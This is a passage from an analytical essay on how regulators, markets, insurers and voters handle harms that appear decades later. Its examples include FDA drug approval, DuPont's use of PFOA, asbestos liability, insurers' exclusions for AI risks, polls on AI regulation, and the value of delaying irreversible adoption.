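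The market test is the weakest part of Peltzman's argument, because sales are a poor guide to whether a drug works and a worse guide to whether it does harm twenty years later. When the FDA reviewed the older drugs, it judged nearly a third of them ineffective, although doctors had been prescribing many of them for years. Doctors also gave pregnant women diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriage. A trial of about 1,600 women showed in 1953 that it didn't work, but many doctors kept prescribing it until 1971.

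A 1977 essay from the Cato Institute complained that policymakers had given studies like Peltzman's an "exceedingly chilly reception", but conceded that there was no obvious way to decide whether the FDA was too quick to approve drugs or too quick to reject them. The 1962 law probably did reduce the supply of new drugs, as Peltzman found, and some of the missing drugs would have saved lives, but his estimate of the size of the reduction has held up less well.

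Americans did sometimes have to wait for medicines already available abroad, a delay critics called the "drug lag". British doctors were using several beta blockers, a class of heart drug, well before their American colleagues could. When the FDA approved one for heart attack survivors in 1981, it expected the drug to save thousands of lives a year, and critics pointed out that earlier approval could therefore have saved thousands more. But Britain's early approvals also included practolol, a beta blocker that went on sale in 1970. Doctors took about four years to realise that it could damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen, a harm that most Americans avoided because of the wait.

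Starting in 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the United States came to approve most new drugs before Europe did. *Peltzman Revisited* finds unprecedented net benefits from the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020, and net gains for consumers from easier approval of generic drugs. Both are favourable cases for speed, because the pandemic was killing thousands of people a day and generics are copies of drugs that patients have already taken for years.

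### The dispute over 88 alleged false alarms

If regulators were generally too cautious, many restrictions should later have proved needless. A review first published as *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) found only four such restrictions among 88 alleged cases. To decide whether later evidence gave the required "high confidence" that a risk was absent, the researchers looked first for the conclusions of international scientific panels, then for national reviews, and searched journals only when neither existed.

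In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) welcomed the attempt but objected that the review used much looser criteria to call a risk real than to call it false. For example, it treated assumptions about how much contaminated soil children swallow as evidence that feared dioxin risks were real, and it accepted some statistical associations as causal. Such criteria can classify a nonexistent risk as real, which might explain why the researchers found so few false alarms. A hostile commentary from Cambridge Network adds that the researchers set the confidence level by their own judgement.

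Cox's objection is strong. A fairer review would require the same confidence for both verdicts, and some of the roughly thirty "real" risks would probably then move to the undecided group. Asking only whether a risk existed is also a problem, because a regulation may not be worthwhile even when the hazard is real. Acid rain counted as a real risk because it had damaged some sensitive mountain forests, although the critics' complaint was that the alarm had been exaggerated.

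Nuclear power shows how much the categories matter. Critics had argued that fear of accidents stopped reactor construction in the United States and left the country dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner rejected the case partly because nuclear power was expensive and produced radioactive waste. Those problems help explain why utilities stopped ordering reactors, but they don't show whether the fear of accidents was proportionate.

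Only two of the four accepted cases, saccharin and food irradiation, involved limits on a product. In the swine flu case, the American government vaccinated about 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. In the maize blight case, the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize. The saccharin case also shows how long such limits can last. The United States required a warning label in 1977, after studies linked saccharin to bladder cancer in rats, and dropped the requirement only in 2000.

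The review shows that many familiar stories of over-regulation turn out to be wrong when checked, but it cannot show that false alarms are rare. Most of its 88 cases came from a few books and reports by critics of regulation, and nobody has followed a random sample of regulatory decisions for forty years.

### The precautionary principle and Sunstein's objection

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for acting before the evidence is complete. Under the weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This leaves open what to do. The World Charter for Nature, a 1982 UN resolution, has a strong version. People who propose an activity that may seriously harm nature must show that its benefits outweigh the damage, and the activity should not go ahead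 if nobody fully understands its possible harms.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries some poorly understood danger. A ban on nuclear power may mean more coal, and slow drug approval may let patients die. Sunstein thinks people find guidance in the principle only because they notice some dangers and overlook others. They pay more attention to risks that come easily to mind and to losses relative to the status quo, and they worry more about artificial hazards than natural ones.

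The philosopher Daniel Steel developed the best reply in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He argues that a usable version of the principle must state how serious the harm has to be and how much evidence is enough. It must also be consistent, which means it must not forbid the same precaution it justifies. Among the precautions that pass this test, the regulator should choose one that costs no more than necessary.

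A rule against plausible threats of grave and lasting damage to health would have ruled out CFC sprays in the 1970s but allowed a ban on them, since pump sprays threatened nothing comparable. The same rule would have favoured keeping lead out of gasoline in 1925, when doing so would probably have meant more expensive fuel or less efficient engines for a while. The rule is much harder to apply to nuclear power. Coal smoke kills people and carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so a rule strict enough to stop the reactors may also forbid replacing them with coal.

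Steel's reply therefore refutes the claim that precaution can never give guidance, but Sunstein is right about cases with grave dangers on both sides, where officials have to compare the dangers directly. Sunstein also accepts a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophic risks whose probabilities nobody can estimate, so the two disagree less than it may seem.

### When the bias runs towards delay and when towards haste

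Agencies are most biased towards approving too slowly when they control entry to the market, a mistake would soon produce recognisable victims, and the people who would benefit from the product don't know it. Thalidomide met the first two conditions. Its victims were recognisable because they had a rare and unmistakable injury within months of exposure. The third condition can change. People with AIDS, for example, knew which drugs they were waiting for, and the FDA moved faster after they protested outside its headquarters in 1988.

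Products that need no approval, or already have it, are more likely to stay on sale too long, especially if the harm is slow and looks like ordinary illness. Leaded gasoline matched this description closely, but CFCs matched it less well after 1985, when the ozone hole made the damage visible.

The same agency can both approve harmful drugs and delay good ones. The FDA approved diethylstilbestrol for use in pregnancy in 1947. In 1971 doctors found that it had caused a rare vaginal cancer in some of the daughters of women who took it, fourteen or more years after their birth. No trial of ordinary length would have found this, however strict the agency had been. Making every company wait another year for approval would have delayed good drugs without revealing the cancer risk.

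Approval can also make a cautious regulator slow to act, because the burden of proof may shift to the regulator once a product is on the market. The makers of antibiotics for animal feed needed the FDA's permission to start selling them. Once they had it, the burden fell on the agency, and its 1977 proposal to take penicillin out of feed was never adopted.

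## Do markets put a price on harms that arrive decades later?

In principle, markets can restrain late harms without a regulator. A company that expects to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to prevent it now, and it usually knows more about its product than any regulator does. Suppose a factory could fit a $1 million filter today and avoid paying $10 million in damages in thirty years. At 5% interest, it would have to set aside $2.3 million now to meet the later bill, so the filter is cheaper. If the managers skipped the filter anyway, well-informed investors would pay less for the shares and insurers would charge more for liability cover, long before anyone fell ill.

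Legal liability puts a price on late harms only if somebody notices the harm, traces it to the company and sues in time. The company must also still have the money, and the people running it today must care about damages that their successors will pay.

### How the expected bill shrinks

Companies often discount at higher rates than governments do. At 10%, the factory's $10 million bill is worth only $573,000 today, and the filter no longer pays for itself.

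Doubt about what caused an illness can spare a company from paying any damages. Courts usually ask whether the defendant's product more likely than not caused the plaintiff's illness. If a chemical raises the number of cases of a common cancer in a town from 100 to 150, the chance that it caused any particular case is one in three. A court that applied the test strictly would award nothing to anyone, although the chemical caused 50 cancers. Asbestos was unusual because one of the cancers it causes, mesothelioma, which affects the lining of the lungs or abdomen, has few other causes.

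Legal time limits can also expire before an illness appears. Under the European Union's 1985 directive on product liability, a producer's liability ended 10 years after the product went on the market. The 2024 version allows 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear, but mesothelioma often takes more than 30 years to develop.

A chief executive usually leaves within ten years, before harms that take decades appear, and bonuses tend to depend on current earnings. The share price could correct for this if investors knew about the future liability, but managers often know about it first and have little reason to disclose it.

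### The judgment-proof problem

A company cannot pay more than it has, and limited liability protects its shareholders' other wealth. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how this affects incentives. If a firm worth $100 million has a plant with a 2% chance of causing $1 billion of harm, the expected harm is $20 million. But the firm can lose only $100 million, so its own expected loss is $2 million.

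The firm will run the plant for a profit of $5 million, even though the expected harm is $20 million. It will also spend too little on safety. A $10 million system that cut the chance of disaster to 0.5% would prevent $15 million of expected harm but save the firm only $1.5 million. The firm has little reason to insure, either. A fair premium for full cover would be $20 million, and $18 million of that would pay for losses that the firm could otherwise leave to the victims. Larger damages would not change these decisions, because a disaster would already take everything the firm has.

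The problem is milder under a negligence rule, where a firm that takes proper care owes nothing. Suppose a simpler safety system reduced risk by the same amount for $1.8 million. If the firm had to pay for any accident, it would still refuse to buy the system, which would save it only $1.5 million. Under the negligence rule, buying the system would remove its whole $2 million expected loss, so the firm would buy it.

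Delay makes the judgment-proof problem worse, because a firm has decades to pay out its profits or move the dangerous business into a separate company. Governments can require firms to hold minimum assets, buy insurance, or post bonds in advance. But Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, points out that asset and insurance requirements can exclude small firms whose work is worthwhile. Compulsory insurance can also weaken a firm's incentive to be careful if the insurer cannot observe what it does.

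### DuPont's decision in 1984

DuPont could afford to pay for the damage it caused, but it may still have had no financial reason to prevent it. From 1951, its West Virginia plant used the chemical PFOA to make Teflon. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) use internal documents disclosed in lawsuits to reconstruct what the company knew. By the early 1980s, DuPont knew that PFOA was toxic to animals, did not break down in the environment and built up in human blood. It had also monitored the babies of seven women who worked with the chemical, and two of the babies had birth defects.

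In 1984 DuPont employees quietly collected tap water from nearby communities and found PFOA in it. Executives met that May to decide whether to stop using PFOA, continue with equipment to reduce the emissions, or continue without it. They understood that the medical and legal departments favoured stopping, but worried about losing a very profitable business. The company continued without the equipment and more than doubled production.

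Shapira and Zingales estimated what each outcome was worth in 1984:

| Item | Present value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| DuPont's profit from using PFOA | $760 million to $1.5 billion |
| Harm to the health of 70,000 people near the plant | $369 million |
| Building and running an incinerator for the waste | $18.8 million |
| Fines, settlements and related costs, 1997–2017 | About $100 million |

The incinerator would have been worth building for society, since it would have cost about a twentieth of the harm, even though the estimate of harm covers only six diseases and leaves out environmental damage. But DuPont had to compare that cost with its legal bill, which eventually came to about $1.1 billion, most of it due 21 to 33 years later. At the 9.8% return then available on US Treasury bills, the $670 million settlement of 2017 was worth only about $31 million in 1984.

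Spending $18.8 million to avoid a $100 million bill makes sense only if the chance of having to pay is at least 19%. Shapira and Zingales think DuPont's managers would have estimated a lower chance, because the company was caught through a series of unlikely events. A lawyer who normally defended chemical companies took the case and obtained unusually frank emails. West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people to sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. The lawyers then used settlement money to pay residents $400 each for blood tests and interviews, which produced a health study of about 65,000 people.

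The chain of events that exposed DuPont was less likely than exposure itself, because another lawyer or a regulator might have exposed the company in a different way. That chain is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that companies expected to escape notice. Better evidence comes from 1991, when the EPA offered reduced penalties to chemical companies that reported risks late. It received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years.

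The 19% figure also depends on the discount rate and on how much of the later legal costs an incinerator would have prevented. Interest rates were very high in 1984. At a discount rate of 5%, the legal bill would have had a present value of about $300 million and the break-even chance would have been below 10%, even without discounting the cost of the incinerator. But DuPont had already been releasing PFOA for 33 years, which an incinerator could not have undone. If it had prevented only half of the later legal costs, the break-even chance would have been about 38%.

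The study shows that a bill of more than a billion dollars can be too distant to make a cheap precaution profitable. It does not show that DuPont's executives made this calculation. The memo of the 1984 meeting recorded a consensus that low-level exposure was not a health hazard, and Shapira and Zingales accept that the documents contain no clear evidence of a conscious decision to harm people. One case also cannot show how common such decisions are. Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont because its good reputation made it an unlikely offender.

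Larger penalties might make matters worse by discouraging companies from studying their own products. When DuPont's scientists asked for money in 1991 to study the effects of exposure, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued".

### Can reputation and investors act sooner?

Customers and investors can act before a court does. Many American shoppers stopped buying aerosol sprays in the 1970s before the government banned CFCs in them. There is also some evidence that market prices can reflect harms decades away. Bernstein, Gustafson and Lewis (2019) found that American homes exposed to future sea-level rise sold for about 7% less than similar homes, although Murfin and Spiegel (2020), who compared homes differently, found little effect. But the buyer of a threatened house will bear the loss, whereas someone who bought DuPont shares in 1984 faced only the chance that the company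 would have to pay for the kidney cancer of someone living near one of its plants.

Investors have also pressed companies directly. In 2022, a group managing about $8 trillion urged chemical makers to phase out the family of chemicals that includes PFOA. Soon afterwards 3M, which had once supplied PFOA to DuPont, said it would stop making the whole family by the end of 2025. 3M was already facing thousands of lawsuits and stricter regulation when it announced this, so it is hard to say how much the investors contributed.

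A company's reputation can suffer before any court rules against it, but only once the facts are public. Concern for reputation did little to restrain DuPont, which scored highly on environmental measures while it was releasing PFOA because outsiders did not know what it was releasing. When 3M stopped supplying the chemical in the early 2000s, DuPont began making its own. By the time the story came out, the managers of the 1980s had died, retired or escaped mention in the press. Shapira and Zingales also cite a survey of research by the finance scholar Jonathan Karpoff, which found that polluters generally suffer little loss of reputation. This makes sense because the people they harm are often not their customers.

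### Asbestos claims outlived the companies

Unlike DuPont, which survived to pay, Johns-Manville, once the largest American asbestos manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982. By the early 2000s, the trust for its victims was paying only 5% of the value of each claim to save money for people who had yet to fall ill, according to EHS Today's *Cost of Asbestos Claims Now Tops $54 Billion*. The American Academy of Actuaries (2003) counted at least 67 asbestos-related bankruptcies by March of that year.

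As the main manufacturers failed, victims sued companies with weaker connections to asbestos. *Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives* (Carroll, Hensler and colleagues, 2005) reports that about 730,000 Americans had filed claims by the end of 2002, and that defendants and insurers had paid $70 billion. Asbestos eventually carried a very high price, but defendants and insurers paid most of it long after builders and shipyards had installed the material, and part of it fell on companies that had contributed little to the harm.

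From the 1950s, the Lloyd's of London insurance market sold American companies liability policies with no overall limit, even though factory inspectors had described the danger of asbestos in 1898. A critical article published by the American Bankruptcy Institute calls these policies "blank checks" for asbestos and pollution risks. They typically covered any injury that occurred while they were in force, however late the claim, so a premium from 1960 might have to pay for a lawsuit in 1990.

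According to that article, Lloyd's was insolvent by 1996. Lloyd's moved nearly all its pre-1993 liabilities into a new company, Equitas, but even then the forecasts were too low. Equitas had recently added £711 million to its reserves, bringing them to over £9 billion, when Insurance Journal (2000) reported that American claims might use up more than the added money.

Insurers can avoid a repeat by selling claims-made policies, which pay only for claims made while the policy is in force. This protects the insurer, but the premium no longer has to reflect harm that will appear decades later.

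### Which insurers cover AI?

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI and so covered many AI losses by default, which lawyers call "silent AI" (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) lists Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, AIG and Tokio Marine among the insurers that have filed for AI exclusions. W.R. Berkley went further in 2025 with an "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of policy, including those that protect company directors. State regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests, according to a report in The Information cited in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*.

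Insurers that are allowed to exclude AI may choose not to. AIG, for example, says it has no current plans to use its exclusion. In July 2026, a Verisk executive who had helped write the standard exclusions did not know how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). A month later, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported data showing 2,369 generative-AI exclusions in force. Some British insurers are instead writing AI cover explicitly into their policies, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

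Insurers sell specialist AI cover, but the limits are far below the claims AI developers face. Munich Re has insured AI systems since 2018 against performing below an agreed level. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers up to $50 million. In June 2026 the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle one copyright case.

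### What an AI exclusion says about the risk

An insurer may refuse to cover a harm that it considers unlikely. According to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could absorb one loss of $400 million, but not thousands of claims from the same cause.

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, the insurer will pay about $100 million a year, and almost never less than $70 million or more than $130 million. Now suppose that all the customers use the same AI model, and that a fault with a 1% chance of occurring each year would trigger every claim at once. The insurer will pay nothing in most years, but about once a century it will owe $10 billion. The average loss is the same in both cases, but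 only an insurer with $10 billion available can safely sell the second kind of cover.

Insurers also lack the information to set a price. AI losses have ranged from C$812, which a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay after its chatbot misled a customer, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. Insurers often can't tell which models their customers use or how carefully. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks", according to CSIS. The exclusions are therefore poor evidence that insurers expect AI to do great harm, just as the unlimited policies of the 1950s were poor evidence that asbestos was safe.

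When AI insurance premiums are informative, they mostly reflect risks in the near future. Munich Re has to estimate how often a particular system will miss its target. Testudo, which began selling AI cover in January 2026, uses claims-made policies, so it mainly has to predict lawsuits in the coming year. Most AI lawsuits so far concern matters such as copyright, privacy and discrimination, where people can sue soon after the event. A harm that took thirty years to appear would have almost no effect on these premiums.

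The insurance market may improve as insurers collect data, and some proposals for AI liability law would require developers to buy insurance. But cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. It took about twenty years to become mainstream, and the legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in 2025 that it had done little to improve security. Insurers competed on price and breadth of coverage, asked customers to take only superficial precautions, and routinely reimbursed ransoms paid to hackers.

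## Does the public discount late harms?

Voters could make up for some of the failings of regulators and markets by rewarding politicians who prevent future damage. It is hard to tell whether they do, because an election depends on many issues. Natural disasters are a clearer test than most, since a government can spend money before or after a flood, and the amounts differ from place to place.

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending in more than 3,000 American counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, which includes flood defences and emergency planning. Healy and Malhotra tracked how each county's vote changed as spending there changed, so lasting differences between counties could not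 explain the results.

Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points of the vote in a county, or roughly one vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, although each dollar prevented about $7.37 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 in the long run after allowing for interest and wear.

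The $15 is an average over the projects the government chose, which were probably the most urgent, so an extra dollar would do less. The estimate's standard error implies a range of roughly $3 to $27, but even $3 would be a good return.

### Is impatience the cause?

Healy and Malhotra found little sign that voters were impatient, despite the word "myopic" in their title. Relief spending won about as many votes when they counted three years of it as when they counted only the year before the election. But this comparison mainly tests whether voters forget past spending. The political scientists Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews also point out in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012) that a difference of two years may be too small to show an effect of timing.

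Voters rewarded disaster relief that went directly to individuals, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops, but not relief that paid for shared needs such as clearing debris. Almost all preparedness spending pays for shared protection, so voters may fail to reward it simply because they don't receive the money themselves.

The public may not know about spending on disaster preparedness. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, in which 69% gave priority to prevention and 20% to relief. Most people in the more sceptical groups, including those with little trust in government, also put prevention first. Prevention kept its lead after respondents read arguments for both sides, and ballot measures to fund it passed about as often as other ballot measures.

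These results are evidence against the idea that voters don't care about prevention. They fit better with Gilens and colleagues' suggestion that the news covers relief but not prevention. But the respondents were not a random sample of the population, and although the survey mentioned that more spending might require higher taxes, they could agree that prevention should come first without paying anything.

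### Doubt that the benefits will arrive

Jacobs and Matthews tested the effect of delay more directly. For *Does Timing Matter?* (2008), they asked 1,067 American adults about a reform of Social Security, the federal pension programme. The reform would immediately raise taxes a little and cut pensions a little to avoid much larger changes later. The researchers told each person, at random, that without the reform the larger changes would come in 5, 10 or 40 years.

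On a scale from 0 to 1, support for the reform was 0.10 higher when its benefits were 5 years away than when they were 40 years away. This is a moderate effect, about as large as the difference associated with having a college degree. People who trusted the government to spend money wisely showed no detectable discount. That is surprising, because the reform's costs began at once, and even a patient person should have preferred the 5-year version to paying for 35 more years before getting anything back.

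Jacobs and Matthews concluded that people discounted the future mostly because they doubted that the government would deliver the promised benefits. A later government might spend the money on something else, for instance. The researchers could not assign trust at random, so trusting people may differ from others in ways that also affect their views of the future.

In later experiments, summarised in *Why citizens don't like paying for public goods* (2015), Jacobs and Matthews avoid this problem by randomly varying who would manage the money. Support for a higher fuel tax to repair roads was one-third higher when local governments or the Army Corps of Engineers would run the project than when Congress would oversee it. Putting tax revenue in a trust fund reserved for one purpose also increased support, but giving budget decisions to unelected, nonpartisan officials had little effect.

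Doubt and impatience call for different remedies. Suppose a policy costs someone $60 now and provides a later benefit that they would value at $100 today if it were certain. If they think there is only a 50% chance of receiving it, they will value it at $50 and reject the policy. A trust fund that raises the chance to 80% would change their mind. But if an impatient person values the benefit at only $50 even when it is certain, no guarantee will help, and the government has to bring the benefit forward or reduce the initial cost.

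These experiments concerned public spending, so applying them to hazardous products is an extrapolation. But a ban on a product with late harms is similar, because people give up something useful now and have to trust that the ban will last and work. Distrust is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Immediate rewards or delayed gratification?*, a separate experiment on policies whose benefits take several electoral cycles to arrive, found only a slight preference for earlier benefits.

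### Dread and familiarity

People also have to regard something as a danger before they can weigh its future costs. The American psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues studied how they do this by asking several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. The rankings below, from surveys in the 1970s, compare 40 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, with 15 professional risk experts:

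| Activity or technology | League members' rank | Experts' rank |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 1 |
| Spray cans | 14 | 26 |
| X-rays | 22 | 7 |
| Prescription antibiotics | 28 | 24 |

The experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths each activity caused in a year, while the other groups' rankings depended more on the kind of danger. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic reported that most of the characteristics that mattered fell into two clusters. "Dread" covers dangers that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, and "unknown risk" covers dangers that are new, invisible, delayed or poorly understood by science. Dread better predicted how risky people thought something was and how strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

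Slow harms tend to cause little dread because they kill people one at a time. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* gives the example of heart disease, which frightens people less than plane crashes although it kills far more of them. Familiarity reduces concern further. By the 1950s, people had been buying leaded gasoline for decades without seeing anyone fall ill.

People do not always worry less about a delayed or invisible harm. They have no reason to worry until someone warns them, but after a warning, being unable to see the danger can make it more frightening, especially if the technology is new. League members ranked spray cans much higher for risk than the experts did, perhaps because the ozone warning was in the news. The ozone hole later gave the public a visible sign of the damage.

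The samples were very small and unrepresentative, so the exact ranks mean little. Later studies in many countries found broadly similar patterns, though the importance of each characteristic varied.

### Why successful prevention gets little credit

Residents can judge the value of a flood relief cheque much more easily than the value of a levee. If the levee holds, they can't see the flood that would have happened without it, and they may reasonably wonder whether it was needed.

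In the late 1990s, the American government's Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters. Local leaders and businesses took part, which made the work more visible than usual. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democratic vote share was 1.9 points more favourable to the party in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this as only suggestive, because the chosen communities may have differed in other ways. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. The programme was later credited with limiting the earthquake's damage.

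Officials sometimes get credit for preventing a harm when people can see it happen elsewhere. In 1962, President Kennedy gave a medal to Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who had refused to approve thalidomide, after the drug had caused birth defects in Europe. Late harms seldom allow such a comparison in time, because most countries adopt a popular technology within a few years of one another.

Public concern may fade quickly even after a disaster. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named hurricane protection as their top concern. Part of this drop comes from counting two choices in 2006 and only one in 2008, but that can't account for most of it.

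### When the public was more cautious than the experts

Public opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified crops is the best evidence against a general public bias towards ignoring late harms. In November 1978, before the accident at Three Mile Island, Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% not to open a finished nuclear power station. In the European Union, public opposition helped to stop new approvals of genetically modified crops from 1998 to 2004, and farmers there still grow very few.

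Surveys that the Pew Research Center published in 2015 compared American adults with members of a large scientific society. Only 37% of the public thought genetically modified food was safe to eat, compared with 88% of the scientists. Support for building more nuclear power stations was 45% among the public and 65% among the scientists. The public's caution was not necessarily mistaken, particularly about nuclear power, where people may reasonably disagree about how to weigh a rare catastrophe against polluted air.

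Part of the explanation is that consumers saw little benefit from either technology. Electricity from a reactor works like any other electricity, and the first modified crops mainly helped farmers control weeds and insects. Shoppers therefore seemed to lose nothing by refusing them. Refrigerators and antibiotics were obviously useful to the people deciding whether to accept them. Nuclear power carries a risk of sudden accidents as well as slow cancers, so opposition to it is only partly a response to late harm.

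### Worried citizens and eager users of AI

Many people worry about AI even though its benefits to users are obvious. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), a national poll of adults in September 2026, found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. An even larger share, 86%, supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

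Other polls with different wording found smaller but still large majorities. In a survey of 2,140 American adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC on 24–28 September, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). In October, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 66% wanted more regulation of AI, up from 60% in December 2025, and 12% wanted less. More than half of Republicans, Democrats and independents wanted more.

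These answers probably overstate how much people would give up for safety. The phrase "even if it slows down AI development" mentions a sacrifice, but not one that most people can picture making. In the Social Security experiment, support fell when the researchers asked people whether they would pay the costs themselves. The polls also don't isolate late harms. People worry about losing their jobs soon, and in the Quinnipiac poll 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents.

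OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users worldwide in September 2026. People can use AI and still sincerely worry about it. Suppose a chatbot saves someone $200 worth of time a year. If they stop using it, they lose the $200 and AI development continues at the same pace. They might still vote for safety rules that reduced the benefit to $150, because the rules would bind every developer. Navigator Research found that even the heaviest users of AI wanted more regulation. A motorist in the 1920s who worried about lead faced much the same choice, since buying unleaded gasoline would not have cleaned the air on a busy street.

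Users have more immediate influence on companies than citizens do. Their subscriptions pay for further development, and they may complain loudly if a company withdraws a model they like. Citizens have to influence policy through elections, and AI still ranks behind inflation and the economy among the issues Americans want the government to address. Worried voters also have no obvious party to support. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

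Opposition to AI has had more political effect where the harms are local and immediate. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that data centres became a prominent issue in major races before the 2026 midterm elections. Residents can see a data centre and may blame it for higher electricity bills, but a possible loss of control over future AI systems is not visible in this way.

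The public therefore takes some account of late harms. People support policies somewhat less when the benefits are distant, but much of that difference seems to come from distrust, and they can be very cautious about a new technology once someone has warned them. The case that people neglect late harms is most convincing for familiar, useful products whose damage looks like ordinary illness, such as leaded gasoline. Most Americans already say they want precautions with AI, but no one has tested how many would still want them if the rules made the tools they use every day noticeably worse or more expensive.

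## When is it better to wait, and when to adopt and learn?

Even a government that gave late harms their full weight would have to decide when to allow a new technology. Waiting gives up the benefits in the meantime, but it may reveal a danger before people depend on the technology. Early adoption brings the benefits sooner and may also reveal the danger sooner, but it exposes people to that danger. Economists have found that the better choice depends mostly on how hard it is to reverse adoption and on how people find out about the harm.

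### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is too favourable to irreversible choices. If nobody can undo a decision and people will know more later, delaying it has a value of its own, called quasi-option value.

Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 25% chance that it is harmful, in which case using it in the second period does damage of 60. By the start of the second period, everyone will know whether it is harmful, even if nobody has used it.

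| Choice | If safe (75%) | If harmful (25%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, with no way back | 20 | −40 | 5 |
| Wait, then adopt only if it is safe | 10 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Adopt now, then stop if it is harmful | 20 | 10 | 17.5 |

If adoption is irreversible, the government should wait. An analyst who forgot that knowledge would improve would recommend adopting now. On today's odds, using the technology in the second period is worth −5 (the benefit of 10 minus a quarter of 60), so the analyst would assume that a government that waited would never adopt it, and would value waiting at zero. The 7.5 omitted from that valuation is the quasi-option value. It does not come from a dislike of risk, since the table averages the outcomes.

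A large enough early benefit can outweigh quasi-option value. If the first period's benefit were 16, adopting at once would be worth 11 and waiting would still be worth 7.5. Waiting is also pointless if nobody will learn anything in the meantime. Some precautions are hard to undo, too. If a ban would make firms scrap factories they could never afford to rebuild, allowing the product for another year may keep more options open than banning it.

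### Waiting for news of a disaster

In the two-period example, all the news arrives at once. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies a case where it arrives gradually. Each sector of the economy starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, after which every sector using it suffers continuing damage. Some of these sectors can switch back to the old technology, but others cannot.

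Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. If one is, its chance of striking each year stays the same until it strikes, so each year without a disaster makes it a little less likely that one is coming. In the main example, the initial probability that a disaster is coming is 20%, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. The probability that one is still to come falls to 13% after ten years without a disaster, 8% after twenty and 3% after forty.

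A sector should switch when its immediate gain is greater than the expected loss from getting stuck:

N − O > p × λ × k × [O/(r − g_O) + (D − N)/(r − g_N)]

N and O are the yearly output of the new and old technologies, which grow at rates g_N and g_O, and D is the yearly damage after a disaster. The probability that a disaster is coming is p, and λ is the chance that it strikes in a given year if it is coming. The chance that the sector cannot switch back is k, and the discount rate is r. The bracket gives the total loss to a sector that cannot switch back, which loses the old technology's output forever and suffers damage in excess of what the new technology produces. Dividing by the discount rate minus the growth rate converts an endless, growing stream into a present value.

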